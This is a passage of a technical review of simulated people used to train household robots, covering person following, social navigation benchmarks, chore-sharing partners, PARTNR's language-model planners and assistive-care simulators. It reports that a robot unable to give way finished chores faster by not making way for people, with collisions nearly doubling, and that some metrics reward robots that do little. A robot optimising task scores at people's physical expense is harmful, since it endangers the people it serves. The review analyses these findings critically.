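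Once the robot has found the person, the cameras matter more. The depth camera shows where the robot can move, and removing it more than halved the following rate. Replacing it with a colour camera did much less harm, which suggests the policy can judge distance fairly well from ordinary images.

The position signal already gives the person's location, but it measures distance in a straight line, even through walls. A reading of one metre could mean that the person is in front of the robot or in the next room. The detector helps to tell these cases apart, and without it collisions rose from 51% to 64%.

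### Following without a tracking signal

Most homes will not have a tracking device on every resident, so the result without the position signal is more realistic. *Following the Human Thread in Social Navigation* (Scofano, Sampieri and colleagues, 2024) presents a method intended to recover some of the performance the robot loses without that signal. The method, Social Dynamics Adaptation (SDA), trains the robot in two stages.

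In the first stage, the simulator gives the robot the person's recent path as a list of coordinates. A small neural network compresses the path into a short list of numbers, *z*, and the policy uses *z*, the camera images and the previous action to choose the robot's next action. Reinforcement learning trains both networks together, so *z* comes to hold the information about the person's movement that helps the robot earn more reward.

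In the second stage, the researchers freeze the policy and remove the path. They train another network, the adapter, to estimate *z* from what the robot has recently seen and done. The true *z* is still available in the simulator and is used to correct each estimate. After training, the robot uses the adapter's estimate and no longer needs the person's coordinates. The idea is that the robot's recent movements hold clues about the person. If it has just turned left twice to keep someone in view, for example, that person is probably heading left.

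| Robot without the position signal | Found the person | Following rate | Completed the task | Episodes ending in collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 3.0's robot | 76% | 0.29 | 40% | 48% |
| SDA | 91% | 0.39 | 43% | 57% |

A robot completes the task if it finds the person and follows them for 400 steps. SDA is clearly better at finding and following, but it also hits people more often. Scofano and colleagues attribute this to the longer time it spends following them, an average of 390 steps compared with 218 for the older robot. When they ended each episode after 400 steps of following, the collision rates were nearly equal, at 39% and 38%. Dividing the original collision rates by the average following times gives about 1.5 collisions per 1,000 steps of following for SDA and 2.2 for the older robot.

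When the adapter had to estimate the position signal instead of the path, the robot completed the task in only about 3% of episodes. The researchers suggest that the person's distance from the robot is too hard to infer once the person has gone behind a wall.

In these tests, an episode continues after the 400 steps, so the robot can complete it and then hit the person. When the robot had the true path, it completed 50% of episodes and collided in 61%, so it did both in at least 11%.

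A robot's collision rate can also fall because it has become worse at following people. When the researchers added errors to the person detector and briefly retrained SDA, its following rate dropped from 0.39 to 0.30 and its collision rate from 57% to 28%. They attribute the drop in collisions to the robot spending less time following.

Scofano and colleagues also made the simulated person avoid the robot using ORCA, the collision-avoidance rule described earlier. The robot's collision rate fell from 57% to 37%. About a third of its collisions therefore depended on the person walking into a robot that most real people would step around.

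### Getting past people with Falcon

On most journeys, a household robot is going to a place rather than following a person. It may need to take laundry to the bedroom while people cross its path. Gong and colleagues trained a robot called Falcon for this kind of journey in Social-HM3D, their collection of scanned buildings with up to six simulated people. Falcon has a depth camera and receives the direction and distance to its destination, but it has no map and receives no data on people's positions.

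Falcon earns points for progress and for arriving, with a small deduction for each step. It also loses points in three ways that Habitat 3.0's following robot does not. Hitting a person or an obstacle carries a direct penalty. Being within 2 m of a person costs:

*β × e^(−d)*

Here *d* is the distance in metres and *β* sets the size of the penalty. At 1.9 m the robot loses 0.15*β* per step, at 1 m 0.37*β* and at 0.5 m 0.61*β*. The penalties for several people add up, so a robot standing 1 m from each of two people loses 0.74*β* per step.

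Falcon also loses points for blocking the route that someone is about to take. During training, the simulator compares the robot's future position with each person's at every step over a short period ahead. If they would be less than 0.05 m apart, the penalty is:

*β′ / (number of steps ahead + 1)*

The penalty is half of *β′* for an overlap one step ahead and a fifth for one four steps ahead, which encourages the robot to move aside early. But the 0.05 m threshold is very small, because in Social-HM3D the robot and a person touch when their centres are 0.55 m apart. Routes that bring their centres to 0.3 m apart would cause a collision without triggering this penalty. The closeness and blocking penalties also switch off within 2 m of the destination, which in a home could be right beside the person waiting for the laundry, so the robot has less reason to keep its distance or avoid blocking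 people there.

The robot learns from penalties what to avoid, but not how to anticipate it. Falcon therefore also trains the robot to estimate how many people are in the building, where they are, and where they will go next, using correct answers from the simulator. Learning to make these estimates shapes the memory that the policy relies on, and the robot does not need to make them after training.

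The table compares Falcon with versions that lack some of these parts and with three older methods. A*, a standard route-planning algorithm, takes the shortest route and ignores people. The ORCA robot knows everyone's exact position and speed. The Proximity-Aware robot learned to estimate how near people are and in which direction. Personal-space compliance is the share of steps in which the robot is more than 1 m from everyone.

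| Robot | Reached its destination | Hit a person | Personal-space compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 46.1% | 53.5% | 90.6% |
| ORCA | 38.9% | 47.5% | 90.6% |
| Proximity-Aware | 20.1% | 34.0% | 92.9% |
| Falcon without penalties or exercises | 40.9% | 53.5% | 90.8% |
| Falcon with penalties only | 51.2% | 48.1% | 90.4% |
| Falcon with exercises only | 53.6% | 44.9% | 89.3% |
| Falcon | 55.2% | 43.0% | 89.6% |

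The exercises helped more than the penalties. Predicting where people will go was the most useful of the three, and alone raised success from 40.9% to 54.0%. This fits the difficulty of the task of following people, where the robot also has to react before the person arrives.

A collision counts as a failure, so the success and collision rates cannot add up to more than 100%. For Falcon they add up to 98%, so nearly all its failures were collisions. For Proximity-Aware they add up to only 54%. In the other 46% of episodes it neither arrived nor hit anybody, so its collision rate was low partly because it often failed to reach its destination.

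### Scores since Falcon

Social-HM3D's collision rates are not comparable with those for the person-following task, because its episodes last at most about 500 steps, include several people and do not require the robot to stay close to any of them.

The highest success rate comes from the 2025 contest mentioned earlier, described in *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026). The winning team's robot reached its destination in 66.0% of episodes and hit someone in 32.4%. Xiao and colleagues came second with a success rate of 65.6%, a difference of about two episodes out of roughly 500. They added one exercise to Falcon's training, in which the robot learned to give each person a risk score that is 1 within 2 m and falls steadily to 0 at 4 m. This gave it practice at noticing people before it came close enough to lose points.

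*SocialNav-Map* (2025) needs no training on the buildings used in the test. It builds a map as it goes, extends each person's recent path and current heading in a straight line, and treats the predicted positions as temporary obstacles. Its collision rate was 30.4%, compared with 41.6% for Falcon in the same tests. However, it is given the positions and headings of visible people, which Falcon has to work out from depth images. Its success and collision rates add up to 82%, which leaves 18% of its runs unfinished, a larger share than Falcon's.

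Hu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *NavThinker*, trained a model to predict how the scene will change after each action the robot could take. The policy receives these predictions before it chooses an action. This raised success to 59.5%, against 56.3% for Falcon. In a second set of buildings, without further training, NavThinker succeeded less often than Falcon (47.3% against 51.7%) but hit slightly fewer people. Predicting how people will respond to the robot is less useful if they barely respond, which may be the case in Social-HM3D.

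The latest system, HUMA, from July 2026, performs about the same as Falcon when tested with realistic timing. *Think When It Matters* (Ahmadi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how HUMA uses Falcon's policy for most of the journey. When the robot has recently spent too much time close to people, a larger model that interprets images and text plans the next eight actions. HUMA succeeded in 62.1% of episodes and hit someone in 34.5%, but the simulated people stood still while the larger model ran. Each call to that model takes about 2.4 seconds, in which a person walking at 1.25 m/s would cover 3 m. With realistic timing, success fell to 56.9% and collisions rose to 40.2%.

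| Robot | Reached its destination | Hit a person | Personal-space compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Published test episodes* | | | |
| Falcon, as Hu and colleagues report it | 56.3% | 41.2% | 89.8% |
| SocialNav-Map | 51.7% | 30.4% | 89.1% |
| NavThinker | 59.5% | 39.1% | 89.9% |
| HUMA, people frozen during planning | 62.1% | 34.5% | 92.3% |
| HUMA, realistic timing | 56.9% | 40.2% | 91.6% |
| *Private contest episodes* | | | |
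| Falcon | 54.0% | 39.2% | 86.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 65.6% | 33.0% | 86.1% |
| Contest winner | 66.0% | 32.4% | 86.3% |

HUMA's figures are also less precise than they appear. Each of its success and collision rates matches a whole number of episodes out of 174, so the team probably used 174 episodes rather than the full set of more than 1,000. With so few episodes, the margin of error on its success rate is about seven percentage points either way, which is larger than its lead over NavThinker.

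Part of the remaining problem may be how the robot is allowed to move. Hu and colleagues give theirs four actions: forward, turn left, turn right and stop. It cannot back out of a doorway. Because stopping usually signals arrival in this kind of task, it can wait for someone only by turning on the spot. Park, Racca and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*, added a separate command for waiting.

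Park and colleagues also argue that collisions are too rare during training for a policy to learn enough from them, because millions of uneventful steps dilute their effect. Their robot keeps a memory of up to 512 surprising moments, good and bad. For each one, it stores the situation six steps earlier, while there was still time to act. When it meets a similar situation, it can look up what it did before and how that turned out. It can also add new memories after training without changing the policy, which would be useful when it starts living with an unfamiliar family. Their reward function still penalises collisions only lightly, though. It subtracts 0.1 points for a collision, the same as for ten steps of delay, and adds 2.5 for arriving.

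### Whether the scores measure comfort

None of these numbers comes from asking people how they felt with the robot nearby. In 2023, Anthony Francis, Claudia Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating robots that move among people, based on eight principles: safety, comfort, legibility (whether people can tell what the robot is about to do), politeness, social competence, understanding others, taking the initiative to avoid problems, and behaving appropriately for the situation. Social-HM3D's collision rates measure part of safety and its distances measure part of comfort, but its scores mostly leave out the other six.

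Personal-space compliance is a poor measure even of distance. Across the versions of Falcon, the collision rate ranged from 43% to 54%, but compliance only from 89.3% to 90.8%. The version with no social training had the highest compliance and the most collisions. This is probably because compliance is averaged over every step, and in most steps nobody is nearby. Being 0.9 m from a person also lowers compliance as much as touching them.

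A robot that does little can still score well on some measures because it stays out of people's way. In the contest's first phase, one team's robot had the best compliance listed, at 92.1%, and the lowest collision rate, but reached its destination only 19% of the time. Gong and colleagues saw the same pattern in Proximity-Aware, and warn that existing measures may favour comfort over finishing the task in crowded places.

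Researchers disagree on how much personal space people need. Gong and colleagues set the limit at 1 m between the centres of the robot and the person, which leaves 0.45 m between their bodies. *The RoboSense Challenge* gives 0.5 m. If that is also measured between centres, the robot would hit a person before entering their personal space, because the two touch at 0.55 m in Social-HM3D. The organisers may have used 1 m instead, because Falcon's compliance in the first phase, 89.5%, almost exactly matches the figure in its original paper. *FLUX* (2026) bases its limits on the work of Edward Hall, an anthropologist who studied the distances people keep from one another. It measures the time a robot spends within 1.2 m of people and counts each approach to within 0.45 m as a sign of collision risk.

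The way researchers combine the scores can decide which robot wins. The contest's total was:

*0.4 × success + 0.3 × directness + 0.3 × personal-space compliance*

The contest's formula for the total score does not include collisions, although they reduce the success rate. The team with the lowest collision rate, 30.8%, finished tenth. *SocialNav-Map* uses a total that includes collisions, on which its method narrowly beats Falcon. With the contest's formula, the same results would put Falcon ahead by 63.2 to 60.6.

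Collision counts don't measure how severe each collision was. A robot moving at 2.5 m/s has 25 times the kinetic energy it has at 0.5 m/s, but hitting someone at either speed counts as one collision. A person walking into a stationary robot also adds to the robot's collision rate. Ordinary walking can count as a collision too, as it did when Wang and colleagues replayed rough reconstructions of real people's routes.

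Some newer tests measure more. *SONG* (2026) records how smoothly the robot steers and the closest it comes to a person, which an average over all steps would hide. Smooth steering may help people predict where the robot is going, so measuring it captures legibility slightly. But the simulator still calculates both measures from positions alone. They don't show whether the robot came up behind someone who had not heard it, or whether that person was carrying a baby. In the person-following task, a robot that stays 1.2 m behind a resident all evening, always facing them, would get a perfect following score, though the resident might well want it to leave.

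## Training a robot to share chores

In Habitat 3.0's other main training task, the robot and a simulated person tidy a house together. They cannot communicate, so the robot has to work out which part of the job the person is doing and do the rest. A robot that had practised with only one simulated partner succeeded almost every time with that partner, but only about half the time with a mixed group of partners. When real people controlled the simulated person, the same robot always finished the job, because the people adapted to it.

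### Two objects and two levels of control

Puig and colleagues call this task social rearrangement. Two objects sit on open surfaces in an unfamiliar house, and each has to go to a particular place on another surface. The robot knows the coordinates of both objects and both destinations, so it doesn't have to search. Like the person-following robot, it has a depth camera and a signal giving the person's position, but it doesn't know what the person intends to do. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (Szot, Jain and colleagues, 2023) had introduced the task with two identical robots, one of which stood in for a human.

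The robot's policy has two levels. The upper level is a neural network that chooses the next skill, such as going to the table or picking up the apple, from a fixed list, and the lower level carries it out. The upper level can also choose a small move forwards or backwards, or a small turn left or right. Whenever the robot comes within 1.5 m of the person, the current skill stops and the upper level chooses again. The robot might then back out of a corridor, or go for the second object because the person is already reaching for the first.

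Only the upper level learns during this training, and the skills it uses are perfect. The robot has a map of the house and instantly picks up any object within reach. The reward for each step is:

*10 on success + 5 for each object picked up or put in place − 5 for a collision − 0.005*

A robot that moved both objects itself would earn 30 points, minus the time penalty. Hitting the person carries the same penalty as 1,000 steps of delay and ends the training episode.

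Meta's *Introducing Habitat 3.0* (2023) presents both sharing the work and giving way in corridors as behaviour that emerges from training. The designers supplied the small moves for giving way and the rule that interrupts the robot at 1.5 m, but the robot had to learn which move to make.

### One partner or several

The *training population* is the set of simulated partners a robot trains with, and an *unseen partner* is one whose behaviour the robot did not encounter in training. Puig and colleagues trained six versions of the robot that differed only in their training populations. In one version, the robot and a single simulated person learned the task together.

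Four other versions used scripted people, in populations of one to four. The first had one person, who always moved the same object. The second had one person for each object. The third added someone who moved both objects, and the fourth added someone who stood still. In the last version, eight simulated people learned alongside the robot, each starting from a different random neural network. The robot worked with one of them, chosen at random, in each episode.

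The team then tested every robot in unfamiliar homes, with its own training partners and with a mixed group of six learned and four scripted partners. Each robot had met about a third of the mixed group during training, so the results for that group partly reflect familiar partners.

The table also gives *relative efficiency*, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number the pair needs. It is 100% if the robot makes no difference and 200% if it halves the time. (The formula printed in the paper could never exceed 100%, so it does not match the results.)

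| Training population | Success: own partners | Success: mixed ten | Efficiency: own partners | Efficiency: mixed ten | Collision rate: own partners | Collision rate: mixed ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One learned | 98.5% | 50.9% | 159% | 106% | 12% | 25% |
| One scripted | 91.2% | 50.4% | 152% | 110% | 9% | 23% |
| Two scripted | 66.9% | 70.2% | 110% | 102% | 10% | 15% |
| Three scripted | 77.8% | 71.8% | 119% | 102% | 12% | 17% |
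| Four scripted | 72.4% | 71.3% | 105% | 104% | 9% | 16% |
| Eight learned | 92.2% | 48.5% | 135% | 100% | 15% | 26% |

Suppose the objects are a cup and a book, and the robot's only training partner always moves the cup. The robot can then succeed by always moving the book and ignoring the partner. With a new partner who also moves only the book, nobody moves the cup and the episode fails. The robot trained with one scripted partner showed this pattern clearly, succeeding nearly always with some of the ten partners and almost never with others. Hardly any of the pairings had a success rate near its average of 50.4%.

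A second scripted partner prevents this shortcut, because the robot can no longer tell in advance which object its partner will leave. Success with the mixed group rose by about 20 percentage points. A third and fourth partner added almost nothing, and the differences among the robots trained with two, three and four partners are well within the variation between partners.

Training with several scripted partners made the robots more consistent but barely changed their average efficiency. A robot with one fixed habit greatly speeds up a partner with the opposite habit but gets in the way of one with the same habit. The robots with the broader training gave most people a little help.

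### Why eight learned partners did not help

The robot that trained with the eight learned partners did no better with the mixed group than robots that trained with a single partner, even though the eight should have provided the most variety. Puig and colleagues attribute this to the eight behaving too much alike. Different random starting points produce different networks, but the reward included nothing to make those networks behave differently.

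Szot and colleagues had found the same problem with their pairs of robots. They trained eight partners from random starting points to tidy a house, and the partners mostly moved the second object. The robot that then trained with them learned to move the first, and could not adapt to partners it had not trained with that also moved the first.

Their solution was to reward the partners for being distinguishable. One network plays all eight partners, and a number from 1 to 8 tells it which one to be. A second network watches what happens and guesses the number. The partners earn extra reward according to:

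*log q*

where *q* is the probability the guesser gives to the correct number. If all eight behave alike, the guesser can do no better than 1/8, and the logarithm is −2.1. If each has an unmistakable habit, *q* approaches 1 and the logarithm approaches 0. The partners therefore gain by choosing different parts of the chore, while the ordinary reward keeps them working towards finishing it. A further term in the reward encourages them to vary their actions.

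With unseen partners, this raised success from 30% to 46% at setting a table, from 57% to 67% at tidying and from 56% to 76% at putting away groceries. When Szot and colleagues removed the guesser but kept the shared network, success at setting a table with unseen partners fell to 23%, although it was 77% with the training partners. Success with familiar partners was again a poor predictor of success with others.

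But more variety does not always help. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) created the most varied training population yet for Overcooked, a simplified cooking game that researchers often use to study teamwork. Their agent coordinated worse with unseen partners than agents with less varied training did. They measured variety in several ways and found that it did not reliably predict success. On a smaller scale, the standing partner in Habitat 3.0's population of four added variety but made no difference.

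The useful differences between simulated people are probably those that change what the robot should do. Puig and colleagues suggest varying how fast the people move, as well as which object they choose. The language-model residents described earlier, from Ma and colleagues and from He and colleagues, vary in their habits and plans for the day.

Other researchers vary the surroundings. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block some of the situations a pair could get into, which exposes the agent to many kinds of imperfect partner. Their agents also worked well with real people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) combines varied partners with varied environments. It reports better results than the methods it was compared with when both the partner and the environment were new, as they are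 for a household robot on its first day with a family.

### Faster without giving way

Puig and colleagues also trained a robot with three scripted partners but without the four small moves. It could still go to places and carry objects, but it could not step back or turn aside to let someone pass.

This robot was better at the chore. With the mixed group, its success rate rose from 71.8% to 76.8% and its relative efficiency from 102% to 112%, but its collision rate nearly doubled, from 17% to 33%. With its own training partners, success rose from 77.8% to 85.7% and collisions from 12% to 32%. The team explains that the robot saved time by not making way for the person.

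Those last two rates, 85.7% and 32%, add up to nearly 118%, so in at least about 18% of episodes the robot hit the person and the pair still got credit for finishing. This is possible because the tests, unlike the training episodes, continued after a collision. A ranking based only on success and speed would place the robot that cannot step aside higher.

The results so far also depend on the robot performing its skills perfectly. When Puig and colleagues used learned skills instead, the success rate of the robot trained with three scripted partners fell from 77.8% to about 41% with those partners, and from 71.8% to 21% with the mixed group. Relative efficiency fell to between 76% and 80%, so the person would have been quicker alone.

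The learned skills for travelling, picking up and putting down each succeeded about 90% of the time in training. Moving one object takes two journeys, one pick-up and one placement, so if failures are independent, all four steps succeed only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The upper level had also never practised with skills that could fail. Puig and colleagues expect training it with the learned skills to help.

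### Thirty people at keyboards

Puig and colleagues also tested the robots with 30 people, who controlled the avatar by keyboard and mouse after a short practice. Each person did ten episodes alone, ten with the robot that had trained with one learned partner, and ten with the robot that had trained with three scripted partners. Because people got better at the task over time, the order varied and nobody did the same episode both with and without a robot. The team used a statistical model to estimate the average time for each condition, accounting for differences between people and houses.

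People needed about 1,253 steps when working alone, 937 with the robot trained with one partner, and 1,015 with the robot trained with three. The table compares these results with those from the ten simulated partners.

| Measure | Partners in the test | Robot trained with one learned partner | Robot trained with three scripted partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Simulated | 50.9% | 71.8% |
| | Real people | 100% | 100% |
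| Relative efficiency | Simulated | 106% | 102% |
| | Real people | 134% | 123% |
| Collision rate | Simulated | 25% | 17% |
| | Real people | 12% | 13% |
| Share of objects the robot moved | Simulated | 45% | 53% |
| | Real people | 36% | 44% |

Both robots clearly saved people time. The difference between the two robots was not statistically significant, though only just (p = 0.053).

Puig and colleagues conclude that tests with simulated people can indicate which robot will do better with real ones, but their evidence is thin. The same robot did better in both settings on efficiency and on the share of objects moved. But the four-point difference in efficiency with simulated partners was tiny compared with the variation between partners, and the difference with real people could have been due to chance. In simulation, the robots differed most in success and also had a large difference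 in collisions, but neither difference appeared with real people.

The simulated partners did not adapt as readily as people do. The participants worked out which object the robot was going for, changed their plans and moved out of its way. This may explain why the robot with the narrower training did so well. If a robot always goes for the book, an attentive person soon learns to take the cup. Someone who is on the phone or has trouble remembering what the robot did last time might not adapt to its habits so easily.

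Collisions still occurred in 12% or 13% of each person's episodes, a high rate for such a simple chore.

The robots probably used perfect skills in this test as well, since they moved 36% to 44% of the objects, compared with 12% for the robot with learned skills. The time savings are therefore closer to an estimate of how much good coordination helps than of what a physical robot would have achieved.

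Simulated partners still rarely adapt the way people do. Zhou and colleagues say their scripted avatars do not capture how a person and a robot continually adjust to each other, and they leave adaptive avatars to future work.

### PARTNR's harder chores

*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a larger test from Meta with more complicated chores, gave a less encouraging result. The benchmark has 100,000 household tasks, given in ordinary language, in 60 simulated houses running in Habitat 3.0. Some tasks can be done in any order, while others require a specific sequence or two things placed side by side. Others include a step the robot cannot do, such as washing dishes, so the person has to do it.

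A language model wrote the tasks, and the simulator rejected those that were impossible in a particular house. The team corrected 1,000 tasks by hand and used them as examples for generating the rest. A short program checks each result. If the task is to fill two cups in the kitchen and take them to the dining table, it checks that the steps happened in the right order and that the same two cups were used throughout.

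Language models also do the planning. Chang and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters to a version with 8 billion that they had trained further on successful examples. In the automated tests, another copy of the large model played the person. One large model working alone took 2,519 steps on average, while two copies working as partners took 3,295. A single model controlling both bodies took only 2,298, so the extra body was useful, but the two separate planners coordinated badly. They repeated and sometimes undid each other's work, and the share of actions that achieved nothing rose from about 5% to 21%.

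The team then recruited 129 people to do the tasks with a keyboard and mouse, either alone, in pairs, or with a robot run by one of the models. In each pair, one person controlled the avatar and the other controlled the robot. The participants did 1,000 validation tasks and 1,000 harder test tasks. The efficiency figures below use the earlier definition.

| Who did the chores | Steps, validation tasks | Efficiency | Steps, test tasks | Efficiency |
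|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 3,047 | 100% | 3,938 | 100% |
| Two people | 2,370 | 129% | 2,668 | 148% |
| Person and large-model robot | 4,268 | 71% | 4,080 | 97% |
| Person and small-model robot | 3,443 | 88% | 3,403 | 116% |

In Chang and colleagues' figures, people with the small-model robot finished the test tasks in 14% fewer steps than people working alone. This is an exception to their conclusion that both robots slow people down, which they say the test tasks confirm. People with this robot took about the same time on both sets of tasks, while people alone took much longer on the harder set, so a robot's help may be more useful on longer chores.

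Meta's *Advancing machine intelligence through human-centered research* (2025) says that the newer planner makes people 24% more efficient than existing top models. That matches the difference between the two robots on the validation tasks (4,268 ÷ 3,443 = 1.24). On those tasks, people were faster without a robot than with either one.

Real partners also changed which planning model looked better. With a simulated partner, the large model completed 63% of the test tasks and the small one 51%, and the large model was slightly quicker. With real people, both completed 87%, and the small model's team was 17% quicker. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the time each model takes to choose an action, which in their automated tests was about 4.6 seconds for the large model and about half a second for the small one. A person keeps working during the pause and may finish the job the robot was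 about to start.

People also rescued the robots from their mistakes, which the simulated partner could not do. The large model completed 73% of the validation tasks with a simulated partner and 91% with a person. Part of that increase comes from how the team counted, because people could try a task up to three times, with an explanation of what had gone wrong, and only the best attempt counted. The team had also removed tasks that nobody could solve in six attempts.

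The results probably differ from those of the Habitat 3.0 test because the chores were different, as well as the robots. In Habitat 3.0, the robot knew where both objects were and where they had to go, and a small network chose its actions quickly. PARTNR's robots had to interpret a sentence and find the objects. Both planners date from 2024. Newer models would probably plan better, but they would still need to respond quickly enough to be useful.

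Several later studies use PARTNR with a language model in place of the person. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026) examines what information about a partner helps a planner, and *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026) lets the two planners exchange messages. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) treats the simulated person as a second robot. These experiments can improve planning, but Chang and colleagues' planners ranked differently with this kind of partner than with real people.

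Studies with people have continued in simpler settings. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) reports an online experiment in which 119 people each played three four-minute rounds with different artificial partners. An agent that tried to recognise the person's strategy scored higher than two others, including one simply trained with a varied population. People also trusted it more than the population-trained agent and found the teamwork smoother. The researchers slowed all the agents to the pace of an average player, so speed does not explain the result.

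*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) describes a planned study with people that would check simulated testing more directly. It will test whether agents keep the same ranking when real players replace the simulated partners. The simulated partners have limits on perception and movement taken from research on human physiology, and they behave roughly like real players but vary less.

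### What a keyboard leaves out

A person at a keyboard can make real decisions about the chore, but feels nothing when the robot hits the avatar and has no reason to be more careful next time. Someone standing beside a physical Spot might keep back, wait for it to finish or refuse to work with it. Fear could reduce collisions but make the person and robot slower at the chore. The Habitat 3.0 and PARTNR tests measured steps and completed tasks, so they would not show whether anyone felt uneasy.

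The screen also changes what people know. In Habitat 3.0, markers pointed participants towards the objects. In PARTNR, each participant could see their partner's view in a small window, which made it easier to tell what the robot was doing. People at home don't have that window, although they can hear a robot coming and glance over their shoulder. Habitat 3.0 also supports virtual-reality headsets, which allow some natural head movement but don't reproduce the weight of the robot or the force of a collision.

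The simulations also leave out fatigue, because carrying an object across the house takes only a few key presses. Both studies measure how much of the work the robot takes over, but they cannot show how much physical effort that would spare a person. The Habitat 3.0 robot that trained with three scripted partners was somewhat slower with people than the other robot, but it moved 44% of the objects rather than 36%, so a person with a bad back might well prefer it.

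## Simulated people for handovers and bodily care

A robot that washes an arm or pulls on a sleeve has to touch the person. Habitat 3.0 treats any such contact as a collision, so robots can't use it to practise this kind of work. Researchers in assistive robotics have built other simulated people, whose arms can be weak, stiff or shaky and whose bodies register how hard the robot presses. Robots trained with them often do well in simulation, but several needed retraining before they could help real people.

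Force matters as much as position in these tasks. Researchers measure it in newtons (N), and one newton is roughly the weight of a 100 g apple. A robot can place a sponge on the right part of the arm and still press too hard, or push the elbow further than it can bend. The person's movement matters too, because a weak arm sinks and a trembling one moves away from the spoon.

### Weakness, tremor and stiff joints

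Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues (2019), in *Assistive Gym*, simulated six kinds of care: scratching an itch, washing an arm, feeding, giving a drink, pulling on a sleeve, and lifting an arm back onto a bed. Their simulated man and woman are of average size and have 40 movable joints. Each new person gets one of three impairments at random:

- Weakness multiplies the strength of every joint by a number between 0.25 and 1.
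- Limited movement multiplies the range of every joint by a number between 0.5 and 1.
- Tremor adds an angle of up to 20 degrees to the intended position of the head or arm at one time step and subtracts it at the next.

How far a real person's shoulder can turn depends on the position of the rest of the arm. The simulator therefore uses a neural network trained on motion capture data to check each arm pose, and returns the arm to its previous pose if the new one is impossible.

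The robot earns points for progress, such as getting food into the person's mouth, and loses points for treatment they would dislike. Each penalty is a measure of that treatment multiplied by a weight.

| What costs the robot points | Weight |
|---|---|
| Moving its hand quickly | 0.25 |
| Pressing on the person away from the place that needs help | 0.01 |
| Pressing with more than 10 N near that place | 0.05 |
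| Spilling food or water on the person | 1 |
| Putting food or water into the mouth too fast | 1 |
| Pulling on the body through a garment | 0.01 |
| Pressing hard with a large tool | 0.01 |

The simulated people all have the same weights, so they differ in their abilities but not in what they mind. The penalties also don't affect whether a robot succeeds, so it passes the washing test if it wipes 30% of the markers on the arm, however hard it presses.

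Erickson and colleagues trained the robots with people who held still, then with people who learned to help. In the second case the person and the robot trained together and shared one reward. The table gives the success rate of the highest-scoring of four robots.

| Task | Person holds still | Person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching an itch | 54% | 68% |
| Washing an arm | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
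| Giving a drink | 72% | 79% |
| Pulling on a sleeve | 26% | 89% |
| Lifting an arm onto the bed | 8% | Not tested |

A person who turns their arm over makes the underside much easier to reach. But the team tested each simulated person with the robot that person had learned to help, so, as in the chore-sharing experiments, the pair's success may not carry over to new partners.

*Learning to Assist* (2026) builds on this approach but replaces the robot with a simulated caregiver. The caregiver and the person receiving care learn together, and half of the caregiver's reward is the other person's reward.

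### Eight people in headsets

Virtual reality offers an easy way to check a simulated person, because a real person can take their place without risk of injury. In *Assistive VR Gym*, Erickson, Gu and Kemp (2020) tried this on four of the six tasks with two robots, the PR2 and the smaller Jaco arm. Participants sat in a real wheelchair or lay on a real bed that matched the virtual one, and moved the simulated body with a headset and hand controllers.

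In early trials with members of the laboratory, the robots often failed to approach the person, and in one example the Jaco moved behind the wheelchair instead of scratching the person's arm. The team traced this to two faults in the simulated people, who came in only one height for each sex and never bent at the waist. The team then varied torso height over a range of 20 cm, started the waist at up to 10 degrees from upright in any direction, and retrained the robots.

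Eight able-bodied people aged 19 to 24 then tried both versions, in 16 trials each.

| Task | PR2, original | PR2, revised | Jaco, original | Jaco, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 100% | 100% | 63% | 45% |
| Giving a drink | 75% | 75% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching an itch | 25% | 45% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing an arm | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 55% | 16% | 37% |

The revised robots also got significantly better ratings for success, comfort and expected safety. With simulated people, the two versions had scored about the same, so testing in simulation alone did not reveal the fault.

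The size of the improvement is less certain. Participants always practised with the revised version, which may have favoured it. Washing never met the 30% standard. The safety ratings are even weaker evidence, since participants could not feel the robot's touch.

### Bodies based on patients

Assistive Gym draws its impairments at random, while *RCareWorld* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2022) bases them on clinical data from six people who need care. One had a brainstem stroke, three had spinal cord injuries at different levels, one had cerebral palsy and one had left-side paralysis.

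The data include two ranges for each joint: how far the person can move it, and how far a caregiver can move it for them. A robot can use the second range when it lifts an arm, but can't expect the person to reach that far unaided. The simulated bodies use the SMPL-X surface described earlier, with either muscles or soft tissue underneath. The force from a muscle's contracting part is:

*F = a × F_max × f_L × f_V*

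*a* is how strongly the muscle is activated, from 0 to 1, and *F_max* is the greatest force it can produce. The last two terms adjust for the muscle's current length and shortening speed. Ye and colleagues set *F_max* from a clinician's grading of the patient's strength, which they acknowledge is subjective.

Simulating soft tissue takes a lot of computation. A simulation of one person in an empty scene ran at 507 frames per second with a bare skeleton, 447 with muscles and 87 with soft tissue.

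The rewards are simpler than the bodies. For dressing, the robot loses points only for its distance from the target, so yanking the garment costs it nothing. For washing, the reward is:

*− distance to the elbow − force on the robot's hand*

The trained robot succeeded in 99% of simulated washes, where success meant bringing the sponge to the elbow without exceeding a force limit. Neither that definition nor the reward required the robot to clean the skin on the way.

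Ye and colleagues also tried the washing policy on a real person whose body dimensions resembled those of one simulated patient. It succeeded in four of five trials, using forces of up to 20 N, which the person had agreed were comfortable. The count excluded failures of the markers the robot used to locate the arm.

### How hard the robot presses

A newer washing benchmark scores force directly. In He, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care*, the simulated person has a soft shell over a jointed skeleton. Anchors that act like springs with dampers connect the two:

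*force = K × displacement + D × speed of displacement*

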